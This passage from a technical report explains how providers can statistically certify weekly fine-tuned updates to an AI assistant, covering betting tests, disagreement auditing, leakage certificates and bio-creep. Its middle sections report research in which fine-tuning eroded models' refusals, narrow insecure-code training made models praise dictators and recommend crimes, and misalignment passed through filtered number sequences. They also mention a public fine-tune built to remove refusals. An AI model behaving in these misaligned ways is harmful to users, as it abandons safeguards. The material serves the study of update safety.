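$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 20}{36}} \approx 0.41,$$

or 41 points. Allowing for the tolerance, a candidate would have had to beat the incumbent by about 38 points on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is already above 90%. To reduce the margin to three points, Zhang and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 6,658 examples per digit. For the assistant, with its tolerance of one point, the same formula gives about 60,000 graded questions per subject, every week.

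That would rule out weekly updates for almost anyone, but Hoeffding's inequality is conservative here because it allows for the two models' scores to differ widely on every example. An incumbent and a candidate fine-tuned from it usually give the same answer to most questions. The provider can avoid a lot of grading by taking this agreement into account and by stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

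### Checking the results as they come in

The provider doesn't know in advance how many graded questions a candidate will need, so it would like to grade a few hundred, look at the results, and continue if they are unclear. An ordinary statistical test doesn't allow this, because every extra look gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. The mistake is common in science. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

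An anytime-valid test keeps its error probability no matter how often the results are checked or when testing stops. It is easiest to understand as a series of bets. Suppose the provider wants to show that fewer than 2% of the candidate's programming answers are wrong. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the opposite claim, that the error rate is 2% or more. The odds are fair for an error rate of exactly 2%, so a bet of 1 on a right answer pays back 1/0.98 if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. If the error rate is in fact 2% or more, the provider can't expect to make money, however it bets.

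In a game like this, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20. If the chance were higher, a player who stopped at that point would end up with more than the starting stake on average, and the game would not be fair. So if the stake reaches 20 times its starting value, the provider can reject the claim with an error probability of at most 5%, no matter how many times it has checked the results.

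The boldest strategy is to bet everything on every answer. After $n$ right answers the stake is $(1/0.98)^n$, which first passes 20 at $n = 149$. But a single wrong answer permanently reduces the stake to zero. A model with a true error rate of 1%, well within the limit, has only a 22% chance of answering 149 questions without an error.

The provider could instead bet half its current stake each time. A right answer then multiplies the stake by about 1.0102, and a wrong answer halves it. The stake grows more slowly this way, but an error doesn't reduce it to zero. The provider can also combine the two strategies by splitting its initial stake into two equal parts and, on each answer, betting all of one part and half of the other. The combined game is fair because each part is. The table shows how many graded answers the stake needs to reach 20, assuming that any errors occur before it does.

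| Strategy | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet everything | 149 | never | never |
| Bet half | 296 | 365 | 434 |
| Mix the two | 175 | 433 | 502 |

Betting everything is best against a model that never errs, and betting half is best when the true error rate is 1%. The provider doesn't know the true rate, so it splits its stake between the two bets. Ramdas and colleagues call this the method of mixtures, and in practice statisticians spread the stake over many bets. Being able to check the results at any time requires a larger sample, however. With one error, the betting test needs 433 answers to pass the model, while an ordinary test with a sample size fixed in advance could do so with 236. A better choice of bets would narrow this gap, but usually not close it.

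Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, extend the idea from right and wrong answers to any loss between 0 and 1. They bet against every possible value of the average loss at once, and discard each value when the stake against it reaches 20. The remaining values form a range that shrinks as data arrive, and there is a 95% chance that it contains the true average at every moment. Statisticians call this a confidence sequence. It gives a provider a current upper limit on the risk as well as a pass or fail.

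ZayxShawn uses bets to compare two versions of a model. It counts only the questions that exactly one version answers correctly. If the versions are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that got such a question right. The program bets half its stake on the candidate each time, so eight wins in a row are enough to accept it. In the runs with one real improvement, the program accepted that improvement and nothing else. At the smaller model size for which ZayxShawn gives the counts, it used about 18% fewer evaluations than a rule that accepts any candidate with a higher score.

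This test is stricter than a release rule has to be, because a candidate must be better than the incumbent, and one that is only as good will usually fail. Its 5% error probability applies to each candidate separately, so a series of updates needs its own error budget. ZayxShawn also doesn't claim a proof that covers repeatedly using the same 40 questions to produce new candidates.

### Models can differ only where they disagree

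Let $f$ be the incumbent and $g$ the candidate, and suppose that every answer is either right or wrong. If both models give the same answer to a question, they are both right or both wrong, so that question adds nothing to the difference between their error rates. Only two kinds of question matter:

$$R(g) - R(f) = \Pr(g \text{ wrong}, f \text{ right}) - \Pr(g \text{ right}, f \text{ wrong}).$$

In both cases the models must have given different answers. The two probabilities together therefore can't exceed the disagreement rate $\rho$, the share of questions on which the answers differ, and neither can their difference:

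$$|R(g) - R(f)| \le \rho.$$

If the incumbent and candidate models disagree on 0.6% of questions, the candidate's accuracy can be at most 0.6 percentage points lower, which is within the provider's tolerance. Establishing this limit doesn't require grading any answers. For a loss between 0 and $B$, the candidate's average loss can be at most $B\rho$ higher, where $\rho$ is the fraction of questions on which the models disagree.

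The actual difference in accuracy is usually much smaller than the limit, because a candidate corrects some of the incumbent's errors while making new ones, but it can come close. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, a preprint, independent researcher Balachandran (2026) tested a way of compressing classifiers that an engineer might have thought harmless. The method typically changed about 15% of the classifiers' answers and lowered their accuracy by 14 points.

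### Grading only the disagreements

Balachandran turns this inequality into a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, both models answer users' live questions, but users see only the incumbent's answers. The provider counts disagreements and keeps an anytime-valid upper limit on their rate. The bets used for errors also work here, so 149 agreements in a row would show that the models disagree on fewer than 2% of questions. When the upper limit falls below the tolerance, the provider can release the candidate without grading any answers.

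If the models disagree too often for that, the provider starts the second stage and sends a sample of the disagreements to a grader. If it sends one in four, it counts each graded result four times, to stand in for the three it didn't grade, and counts every agreement as zero. The average of these numbers is an unbiased estimate of the difference in error rate, and the provider puts a confidence sequence around it. If the upper end falls below the tolerance, the provider judges the update safe. If the lower end rises above zero, it judges the update a regression.

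These verdicts overlap. If the tolerance is one point, a candidate that is truly half a point worse is both a regression and safe in Balachandran's sense. It may receive either verdict, depending on which end of the range crosses its threshold first. A provider should therefore decide beforehand how to handle a small but proven regression.

The provider may use another AI model to pick out suspicious disagreements for grading, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of selection. A poor model wastes the grader's time but doesn't invalidate the result. The provider must not select cases because of how they turned out. If staff grade an answer because a user complained about it, the sample contains too many bad answers and the guarantee no longer holds.

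Balachandran proves that the number of graded answers needed grows roughly as $\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\rho$ is the rate at which the models disagree and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. For a provider that doesn't check where the models disagree, the number grows roughly as $\rho/\varepsilon^2$. The paper also proves that no procedure of either kind can do much better. At a disagreement rate of 5%, checking would reduce the number of graded answers by a factor of about 20. The measured savings were smaller. With a tolerance of one point, the number grew in proportion to $\rho$ rather than $\rho^2$, because a term that the simple formula leaves out was still large.

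The savings in labels were still substantial. Of 1,672 audits of harmless updates, 56% ended in a certificate without using any labels. Among the 163 audits in which the models disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, the median was 327 labels, against 2,906 for grading every input. In a separate comparison on 29 pairs of models, Balachandran's method, which chose only from inputs where the models disagreed, needed a median of 70 labels. A method that also chose carefully which inputs to label, but from all inputs, needed about 1,950, so most of the saving comes from ignoring inputs on which the models agree. Balachandran's procedure also caught 651 of 660 regressions of two points or more, and never raised an alarm about an update that was no worse than the incumbent.

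The 56% figure probably overstates how well the method would work for continual fine-tuning. Most of the models were small classifiers, and the harmless updates were changes such as retraining with a different random seed or storing the weights with less precision. For these updates, the typical disagreement rate was 0.05% or less. A provider that fine-tunes its assistant on last week's conversations, however, wants some of the answers to change. Balachandran tested 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, some of which disagreed on as many as 31% of inputs, but these models also classified text, by sentiment or news topic, rather than writing it.

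This restriction matters a great deal for general-purpose models. The argument assumes that the prediction fixes the loss, so identical answers always receive identical marks. Multiple-choice questions satisfy this assumption, but a grader that gives the same essay different marks on different days violates it. Free text poses a more basic problem because two versions of an assistant rarely word an answer identically, so the disagreement rate is close to 100% and the inequality is useless. Balachandran extends the method to scores that change smoothly with a model's numerical output, but leaves open-ended writing judged by a person or model as an unsolved problem.

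A provider could still apply the method to parts of an answer that are easy to compare, such as the recommended dose or whether the assistant told the user to see a doctor. The certificate would then cover only those decisions. (Leakage certificates, in the next section, also rely on counting changed decisions.)

### From a relative bound to an absolute one

Everything so far compares the candidate with the incumbent, but the provider's contract sets an absolute limit of 5%. It can get from one to the other by addition. Suppose it has shown that the incumbent's error rate is at most 4% and that the candidate's is at most one point higher. Then

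$$R(g) = R(f) + [R(g) - R(f)] \le 4\% + 1\% = 5\%.$$

Each of the two results could be wrong, so the provider also has to add their error probabilities. If each has a 2.5% chance of being a wrong pass, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%, even if the two tests share some questions.

This saves grading because the provider needs a full graded sample only for the incumbent. To show a limit of 4% on the incumbent's error rate, with an error probability of 2.5%, it might grade 1,000 answers and find no more than 27 errors. It can then approve the candidate using only the comparison, which for suitable kinds of answers may take a few hundred labels or none. However, the released candidate starts the following week with a limit of 5%, so the provider can't simply allow another one-point increase.

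Both results must also refer to the same inputs and the same way of grading. Providers often test the incumbent on a fixed set of questions but compare the models on whatever users are asking now. The assistant's average error rate is 3.8% on the original mix of subjects, so the 4% limit is true there, but it is 5.6% on the mix that the nurses brought. A candidate that is one point worse on the nurses' mix has an error rate of 6.6%, while the provider adds one point to the 4% limit and gets 5%. Both tests were accurate, but the limit applies to last year's users and the difference was measured on this year's. To correct the sum, the provider has to test the incumbent again on the new mix, or reweight the old results if the error rate within each subject hasn't changed.

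## Changes outside the purpose of an update

A release test can show that a candidate is no worse than the incumbent on the test's questions, but not what else the training changed. Even if the provider trained the candidate only on medical questions, fine-tuning adjusts weights that also affect how the assistant answers legal questions, how it writes programs and which requests it refuses.

### Refusals after harmless training

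Refusals are an early and well-studied example. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) took two models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. One pass through the data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers to harmful test requests from 5.5% to 31.8%. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data reversed only part of the increase. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% with 250 of these examples and 22.1% with 1,000.

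Both models are long out of date, but *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a remedy, reports that ordinary adapter training on medical, mathematical or general instruction data still weakens refusals in newer open models. However, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning had made one model, UltraMedical, safer and three others (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) less safe.

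Changes outside the purpose of an update also depend partly on chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports on 150 checkpoints fine-tuned from two small open models and tested on 440 unsafe instructions. Training on two public instruction sets, which contained no safety-related questions, made the models more harmful in every case. But when the researchers repeated one training run with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Randomness in the models' answers contributed to this spread. A provider therefore has to test the exact weights it will deploy, because a good result from an earlier run of the same training recipe is weak evidence about a new run.

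Fraser and colleagues also trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions. This did much less damage, so the cause seems to be more the new content or format of the answers than the training process.

### Broad misalignment from narrow data

In 2025 Betley and others reported a stranger side effect, called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts how they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight questions the team had selected and 6% on 48 questions it had registered in advance. The second figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was. Most of the effect disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security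 course.

Later work has found limits to this effect. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that, among Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, fine-tuning on insecure code has this effect only on versions specialised for programming. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle and sensitive to minor properties of the training data, such as answer length. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), how far the misalignment extends to a prompt depends on how close that prompt is to the training data in the original model's internal representations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict alignment scores on individual questions from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. If that holds up, a provider might be able to choose its most informative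 test questions before fine-tuning.

The effect is hard to measure from headline rates alone. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that this field needs stronger evidence, fine-tuned models on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. An AI judge classed 5.88% and 4.52% of their coherent answers as misaligned, compared with 4.01% in an earlier study that had used deliberately misaligned code. The paper concludes that harmless data can also cause emergent misalignment, but the judge may have been partly counting something else. A provider that sees a rate of 5% after an update can't tell which explanation applies without a control, such as a copy of the model trained on comparable harmless data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ran matched controls of this kind for eight open models and thirteen datasets. It also found that two models with the same overall rate can be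 misaligned in entirely different ways, so a bound on the overall rate would not limit which kinds of misbehaviour occur.

### What mixed training data bring in

A provider that trains on data from many sources inherits the faults of each. One common fault is that the labels come from a different process than the one that defines a right answer. Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an old and small language model, to judge the mood of tweets. They used 20,000 tweets that a program had labelled by their emoticons, and the model then scored 84.1% on tweets that people had labelled. When they kept GPT-2's weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of them, with 300 of the hand-labelled tweets, it scored 86.3%. The second score rests on just 59 tweets, so the gap proves little,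 but the 20,000 automatic labels evidently gave no advantage over the 300 human ones.

Filtering synthetic data by content is not enough, because the data can carry faults that no inspection of the text would find. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code until it was misaligned, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

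The order of training data also matters, at least for emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* found that, with answer lengths evened out, models repeatedly became misaligned and realigned as their training data changed. A few well-behaved examples had at first seemed to cure a misaligned model immediately, but this was largely an artefact of answer length. A provider that updates its model every week shouldn't assume that a correction will survive later training.

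### Declaring where an update may act

*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, preprint, November 2026) defines a measure of side effects that a provider can compute. Before training, the developer writes down the declared scope, which is the set of inputs on which the update is meant to change behaviour, for instance "medical questions". Leakage is the share of inputs outside this scope on which the candidate makes a different decision from the incumbent. On a multiple-choice question, the decision is the option letter to which the model gives the highest probability.

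The developer has to commit to the scope before training, because afterwards it could draw the boundary around whatever had changed and report no leakage. It commits by publishing a hash of the scope's description. A hash is a short code computed from the text, so it would no longer match if anyone edited the description. The developer must also report how much of the traffic the scope covers, because a scope as broad as "all questions" is worthless, since no update can leak from it.

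Usama and Qadir's measure differs from a limit on disagreement over all inputs. Let $m$ be the share of inputs inside the scope, $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ the share of those on which the decision changes, and $\lambda$ the leakage. The overall disagreement rate is

$$\rho = m\,\lambda_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,\lambda.$$

A single limit on total disagreement between two versions of a model cannot separate intended changes from unintended ones. Suppose the provider declares that an update is meant to change answers to medical questions, which are a fifth of the assistant's traffic, and the update changes 22% of those answers. Even if no other answers change, the two versions disagree on 4.4% of questions, so the update fails a 2% limit for doing what the provider wanted. A 5% limit would pass this update, but it would also pass one that left every medical answer alone and changed 6.25% of the legal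 and programming answers.

Like the first stage of Balachandran's procedure, the test for low leakage is an anytime-valid count of disagreements on ungraded live questions, but it ignores questions inside the update's scope. An update with no leakage passes a 2% limit after 172 questions if the provider fixed that limit beforehand, or after 451 with a more flexible method that gives a running upper bound on the leakage. An update that leaks 1% typically needs 1,070 questions with the first method or 2,340 with the second. The legal exemptions for changes declared in advance presuppose such evidence, and Usama and Qadir know of no earlier method that produces it for language models.

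A provider can't certify leakage below the rate at which rounding alone changes a model's decisions, even for a model it hasn't changed. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on which questions they process together, and this can change a model's choice when two options are nearly tied. Regrouping the questions changed 0.7% of the decisions of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.9% of those of Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that Usama and Qadir studied most.

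### How far the updates leaked

Usama and Qadir used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains as test traffic. Four kinds of update imitated requests a business might make. One taught the model medicine from 2,000 exam questions, and another taught it law from 2,000 items about court cases. A relabelling update made it file science and technology news under business, and the fourth inserted 400 deliberately false facts. The researchers produced 256 variants of these and a few other updates on six models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, using adapters, full fine-tuning, preference optimisation, reinforcement learning and specialised fact editors.

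Only about 7% to 36% of the decisions changed by adapters trained for the medical, legal and relabelling tasks fell inside the declared scope. The medical update to Qwen is the most instructive case because ordinary tests would have missed its changes outside that scope. It changed 22.1% of answers to medical questions and 9.9% of all other answers, yet accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points.

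| Change outside medicine | Share of non-medical questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 4.4% |
| Right answer became wrong | 3.3% |
| One wrong answer replaced another | 2.2% |
| Any change | 9.9% |

This update would pass a non-inferiority test on average accuracy, and it should if the provider promised only average accuracy. But a lawyer who relied on one of the answers in the second row is worse off, and neither the provider nor the lawyer could tell that from the average.

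The relabelling update lowered accuracy outside news by about 11 points, because the model largely learned to prefer option C to option D. The news questions had always listed business as C and science and technology as D. Of the decisions that changed outside news, 82% to 84% moved to C and none moved to D. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, leakage on Qwen fell from 21.8% to 7.9%, and the model still learned the new rule.

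The developer could not have declared a more accurate scope by describing the update's subject. An AI judge that decided whether each question fell within the stated scope predicted the out-of-scope changes about as well as chance. The incumbent's uncertainty was a much better predictor for the medical and legal updates, which changed 50% to 60% of nearly tied answers and well under 1% of the most confident ones. A trial run using a quarter of the training steps predicted the changes well in seven of eight cases. But to hold leakage to 5% with such a forecast, the developer would have had to declare 19% to 40% of all traffic in scope.

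### Forgetting under different kinds of training

Forgetting is the loss of an old skill while a model learns a new one. It is narrower than leakage, which also counts harmless changes. Usama and Qadir cite an observation by Shenfeld and others (2026) that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training when the model learns from its own current answers, and Usama and Qadir's results agree. Reinforcement learning leaked less in all eight matched comparisons, with 5.0% to 27.3% against 8.4% to 32.6% for supervised training. Its leakage was still at least seven times the floor, and the same relabelling run on Qwen leaked 19.7% with one random seed and 8.6% with another. The advantage also fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers disrupts it less than training it on someone else's.

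Reinforcement learning on maths problems, with a program checking the final number, caused the least leakage on the two main models, at 0.8% to 2.0%. These models could already solve most of the problems, and their accuracy rose by at most 1.9 points, so leakage may have been low because the update had little effect. A model with 1.5 billion weights had more to learn and gained 8.1 points. Its side effect showed clearly only when it answered factual questions in its own words. The substance of 36.3% of those answers changed, against a floor of 5.9%, while leakage on multiple-choice questions was still only 3.4%.

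### Why some updates leak more than others

Across all 256 variants, leakage tended to be higher when the candidate's probabilities on questions outside the scope differed more from the incumbent's. Usama and Qadir measure this difference as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The rank correlation between leakage and KL divergence was 0.94, where 1 would mean that both put the variants in exactly the same order.

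Part of this relation is mathematically inevitable. Let $g$ be the gap between the incumbent's probabilities for its chosen option and for the runner-up. For the decision to change, the probabilities must move far enough to close the gap, and that requires

$$\text{KL} \ge \frac{g^2}{2}.$$

If the incumbent gives its choice 90% and the runner-up 5%, the gap is 0.85 and the divergence on that question must be at least 0.36 for the answer to change. If the figures are 48% and 46%, a divergence of 0.0002 may be enough. It is therefore not very surprising that updates which move the probabilities further also change more answers, but nobody could have known beforehand that the relation would be so tight across such different training methods. The relation is also useful in practice because the developer can calculate the divergence without labels and before the audit. Of 99 variants for which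 a bound based on the inequality was below 10% on questions set aside for training, 93 leaked less than 5%.

### Anchoring to the incumbent's decisions

The usual ways to restrain an update did not keep this divergence low enough. With gentler training, the relabelling update still had at least 12% leakage on Qwen and 23% on Llama. Shrinking the finished adapter to a quarter of its strength cut leakage to between 4.4% and 7.5%, but it also cut the share of science articles that the model newly filed under business from about 83 points to between 36 and 45. Mixing in 1,000 questions with the incumbent's own answers reduced Qwen's relabelling leakage to 6.6%, still too high to certify.

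What worked was to penalise the divergence directly, which Usama and Qadir call anchoring. At each training step, the developer shows both models some unlabelled questions $x$ from a set $A$, normally ones outside the scope, and adds a penalty when the new model's probabilities $p_\theta$ move away from the incumbent's probabilities $p_0$:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

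The first term trains the model on the new task. The second penalizes changes to the model's other behavior, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty, which is an old idea. The table gives the results for adapters with $\beta = 1$. Gain is the improvement on the update's own task, in percentage points.

| Model and update | Gain, plain | Leakage, plain | Gain, anchored | Leakage, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
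| Qwen, medical | +2.2 | 9.9% | +2.2 | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | +8.1 | 9.5% | +6.9 | 2.2% |
| Qwen, relabelling | +82.7 | 21.8% | +84.3 | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | +1.3 | 15.9% | +2.5 | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | +8.8 | 15.6% | +11.7 | 3.1% |
| Llama, relabelling | +83.1 | 30.5% | +83.9 | 2.7% |

No plain adapter could be certified even at 5%. With $\beta$ raised to 10 where necessary, all six anchored adapters were certified at that limit after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled questions. The relabelling rows slightly overstate the method's benefit, because anchoring also removed the tendency to choose C. Starting from the version with shuffled options, anchoring cut Qwen's leakage from 7.9% to 1.8%.

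On the larger test of all 6,277 medical questions, anchoring reduced the gain from fine-tuning, a loss that the first row of the table does not show. The plain Qwen update gained 2.8 points, and the anchored versions gained between 1.5 and 2.2. Losing about one point matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model to gain three. Anchoring preserved almost all of the larger gains.

Anchoring also works only under certain conditions. The anchor questions must have the same format as the traffic the provider wants to protect, while their subject matters less. Penalising divergence on general chat text barely helped with multiple-choice questions. Full fine-tuning could be certified only at a very low learning rate (the size of each training step). Mistral-7B, from a third model family, changed too much outside the purpose of the update to pass reliably under any setting.

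A provider could avoid leakage altogether by keeping the old model and sending only in-scope questions to the new one. In the experiments, this lost 10% to 25% of the intended change because the AI judge that sorted the questions recognised only 63% to 77% of those in scope.

Usama and Qadir held back 11,951 questions until the end to check their conclusions. The plain updates leaked about as much on these questions, and all six anchored adapters passed again after retraining with two new seeds. But for three of the anchored updates that used other training methods or the smallest model, they couldn't confirm any medical gain on these questions. A certificate for such an update shows that it changed little outside its scope, even though it may also have changed little within it. The checks come from the preprint itself, but its code and result files are public, so other groups can repeat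 them.

### Leakage over successive updates

Certificates for single updates add up in a simple way. If the present version answers a question differently from the original, then at least one update in between changed that answer. Let $\ell_t$ be the share of all questions that lie outside the scope of update $t$ and whose answer it changed. After $T$ updates,

$$\Pr(\text{answer differs from the original, outside every declared scope}) \le \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_T.$$

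Usama and Qadir applied the medical, legal, relabelling and fact updates one after another, mixing 400 true facts into the last. After four plain updates, 19.0% of Qwen's decisions and 41.1% of Llama's outside all the declared scopes differed from the original model's. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%. Adding the certificates together gave limits of 12.0% and 17.6%, well above the drift measured with anchoring. Comparing the final model directly with the original gave tighter limits of 5.2% and 6.8%, which supports FDA's request for comparisons with the original version.

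When Qwen was trained in a different order, with relabelling first and medicine last, drift peaked at 56.3% under plain training but never exceeded 4.1% in the anchored models. Two orders on one model are too few to establish which order is best in general.

With weekly updates at 5% leakage each, the summed bound reaches 100% after 20 updates, or less than five months, and then no longer limits leakage. The bound also covers fewer questions after each update, because it permanently excludes any question that falls within a declared scope. A provider that has declared medicine, law and programming in successive updates has a lifetime bound on almost none of its assistant's traffic.

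### Averages that hide a rewritten slice

The false-fact update shows that an average can be very misleading. Every training example taught the model to choose an option it had previously treated as false. With no true facts in the mixture, the model learned to avoid its former answer to nearly every question, and Qwen's accuracy outside the scope fell to 7.6%, well below the 28.6% expected from guessing.

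Anchoring reduced Qwen's average leakage from 98.1% to 5.3%, but the anchored model still changed 89% of its answers to neighbouring questions, which ask for the same kind of fact about other subjects. If an edit moves one tower to another city, for example, a neighbouring question might ask where a different tower stands. These questions made up only 3.6% of the test traffic, so they added about three points to the average.

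For the assistant, questions about children's doses might be a slice of that size. A provider that had certified 6% leakage overall could have changed the answers to nearly all of them. Usama and Qadir recommend declaring and certifying every important slice separately, but somebody must again think of each slice beforehand.

### Why open-ended chat could not pass

Most people use an assistant by reading what it writes. The method still works when the written text leads to a choice among options. When the models answered the same multiple-choice questions in free text, five of the six anchored adapters met the 5% limit, and the sixth missed it with an upper bound of 5.1%.

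In open-ended conversation, changing which messages a model processes together can change the substance of its responses, even when its weights stay the same. Usama and Qadir gave Qwen and Llama models 2,000 opening messages from real conversations, and used a larger Qwen model to judge whether two responses had substantively the same content. Regrouping the messages changed the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's responses and 11.4% of Llama's. A model writes one token at a time, based on the tokens before it. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. If this happens early in a response, the model continues from a different word and may end up recommending something else.

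Plain updates changed 40% to 51% of responses, and anchored updates changed 23% to 36%. Anchoring helped, but no version could pass a limit of 5% or even 10%, because the incumbent exceeds both limits when compared with itself. The figures also depend on an AI judge whose accuracy nobody checked against human judgements.

Software that gives identical results no matter how it groups the questions would remove this floor. Usama and Qadir also suggest certifying only the excess over the floor, or reducing each response to the decisions it contains.

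### Leakage and harm

Leakage includes any change outside an update's scope, even an improvement. If a medical update corrects a legal answer, that counts as leakage, and anchoring will tend to prevent it. The plain medical update to Qwen improved accuracy outside its scope, so a provider that anchors gains predictability but loses some accidental improvements.

Low leakage doesn't mean that an update is safe either. Usama and Qadir also compared ten public fine-tunes with their original models on the same multiple-choice questions. The one that changed the fewest answers, 6.1%, was a version of Qwen whose makers had set out to remove its refusals. The medical updates changed a tenth or more of the answers outside medicine but only 1.4% to 2.1% of decisions to refuse unsafe requests, not far above the floor. Qi and colleagues saw a much larger effect on refusals, perhaps because they trained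 on whole helpful replies, while the medical updates were trained on single answer letters.

A leakage certificate limits harm somewhat, because error rates can differ only where answers do. At 5% leakage, however, the error rate outside the scope could still rise by five percentage points, and the provider tolerates a rise of only one. To guarantee that limit without grading answers, the provider would have to certify leakage of no more than 1%, which is about the floor. Grading a sample of the changed answers, as in Balachandran's second stage, would be better, since anchoring leaves few of them. The provider still needs a non-inferiority test inside the scope, which the certificate does not cover.

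The harder problem for continual fine-tuning is declaring an update's scope in advance. Usama and Qadir tested updates that each had one purpose and at most a few thousand examples, not large mixtures of tasks or reinforcement learning from long conversations with users. A provider that trains on everything its users asked recently, as in Cursor's five-hour loop, has no small region to declare. It could split that data by subject and train on one subject at a time, with a declared scope and a certificate for each, but this would use up the lifetime bound several times faster.

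## Errors that build up over many updates

A non-inferiority test allows each candidate to be slightly worse than the incumbent. The assistant's tolerance is one percentage point, so if ten updates each add the full point, the error rate rises from 3.8% to 13.8%. It exceeds the assistant's 5% limit at the second update, even though every test result was correct.

Wrong verdicts build up as well. A candidate just beyond the tolerance has a 5% chance of passing. If all 52 of a year's candidates were like that, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be

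$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%.$$

Stricter tests reduce wrong passes but don't stop tolerances from adding up, so each problem needs its own remedy. A smaller tolerance only slows the decline. At a tenth of a point per week, the error rate can still rise by 5.2 points in a year. A smaller tolerance also requires a larger sample. The sample size grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so cutting the tolerance to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many graded answers.

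### Approval policies and bio-creep

Tolerances can add up in drug trials, where each new drug can be approved despite being slightly worse than the last. Statisticians call the resulting decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They counted a candidate as acceptable if it was within a tolerance of five points on both sensitivity and specificity and better on at least one of them.

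They compared six policies. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity was almost the same.

| Policy | Approves a candidate if | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | never | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | always | no better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Baseline | it passes against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset | it passes against the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
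| BAC | it passes against every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | as BAC, but proven improvements enlarge the budget | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the steady decline, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the worse measure alternating from one candidate to the next. Each candidate was therefore acceptable compared with its predecessor, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Reset approved about nine candidates, and sensitivity fell by about seven points.

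In the other simulation, candidates improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved for ten rounds at a time. Baseline failed here because the original was so weak that nearly every candidate passed when compared with it. The policy approved 42 updates, many of them worse than versions already in service. A provider can't know beforehand which of these two patterns its updates will follow, so it has good reason to compare candidates with more than one earlier version.

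BAC (for "bad approval count") compares a candidate with each approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. The candidate has to pass every comparison so, as with slices, there is no need to correct for multiple comparisons. BAC also limits the significance levels it uses within any 15 rounds to a total of 0.2, which keeps the expected number of bad approvals in that time to at most 0.2.

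This caution delays improvements. When Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who retrained on a growing dataset, BAC and Blind ended with nearly the same sensitivity, 95.2% and 95.8%. But averaged over all 40 rounds, sensitivity was 82.5% under BAC and 92.2% under Blind. Feng and colleagues conclude that BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement. They suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to a policy like BAC.

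### Keeping a fixed reference

The simplest protection against bio-creep is to compare every candidate with a fixed version, such as the original, as well as with the incumbent. If the original's error rate is 3.8% and the tolerance is one percentage point, no correctly tested candidate can exceed 4.8%, however many updates came before it. This is why the FDA asks manufacturers to compare with the original device.

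China's regulator, the NMPA, also uses a reference that stays in place between reviews. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a manufacturer that retrains on new data compares the result with the last registered version. If performance differs by a statistically significant amount, the manufacturer must apply to the NMPA again; otherwise, it can handle the change itself. The choice of reference is sound, but the test has the same flaw as the no-detected-harm rule, because a manufacturer with little test data will rarely find a significant difference.

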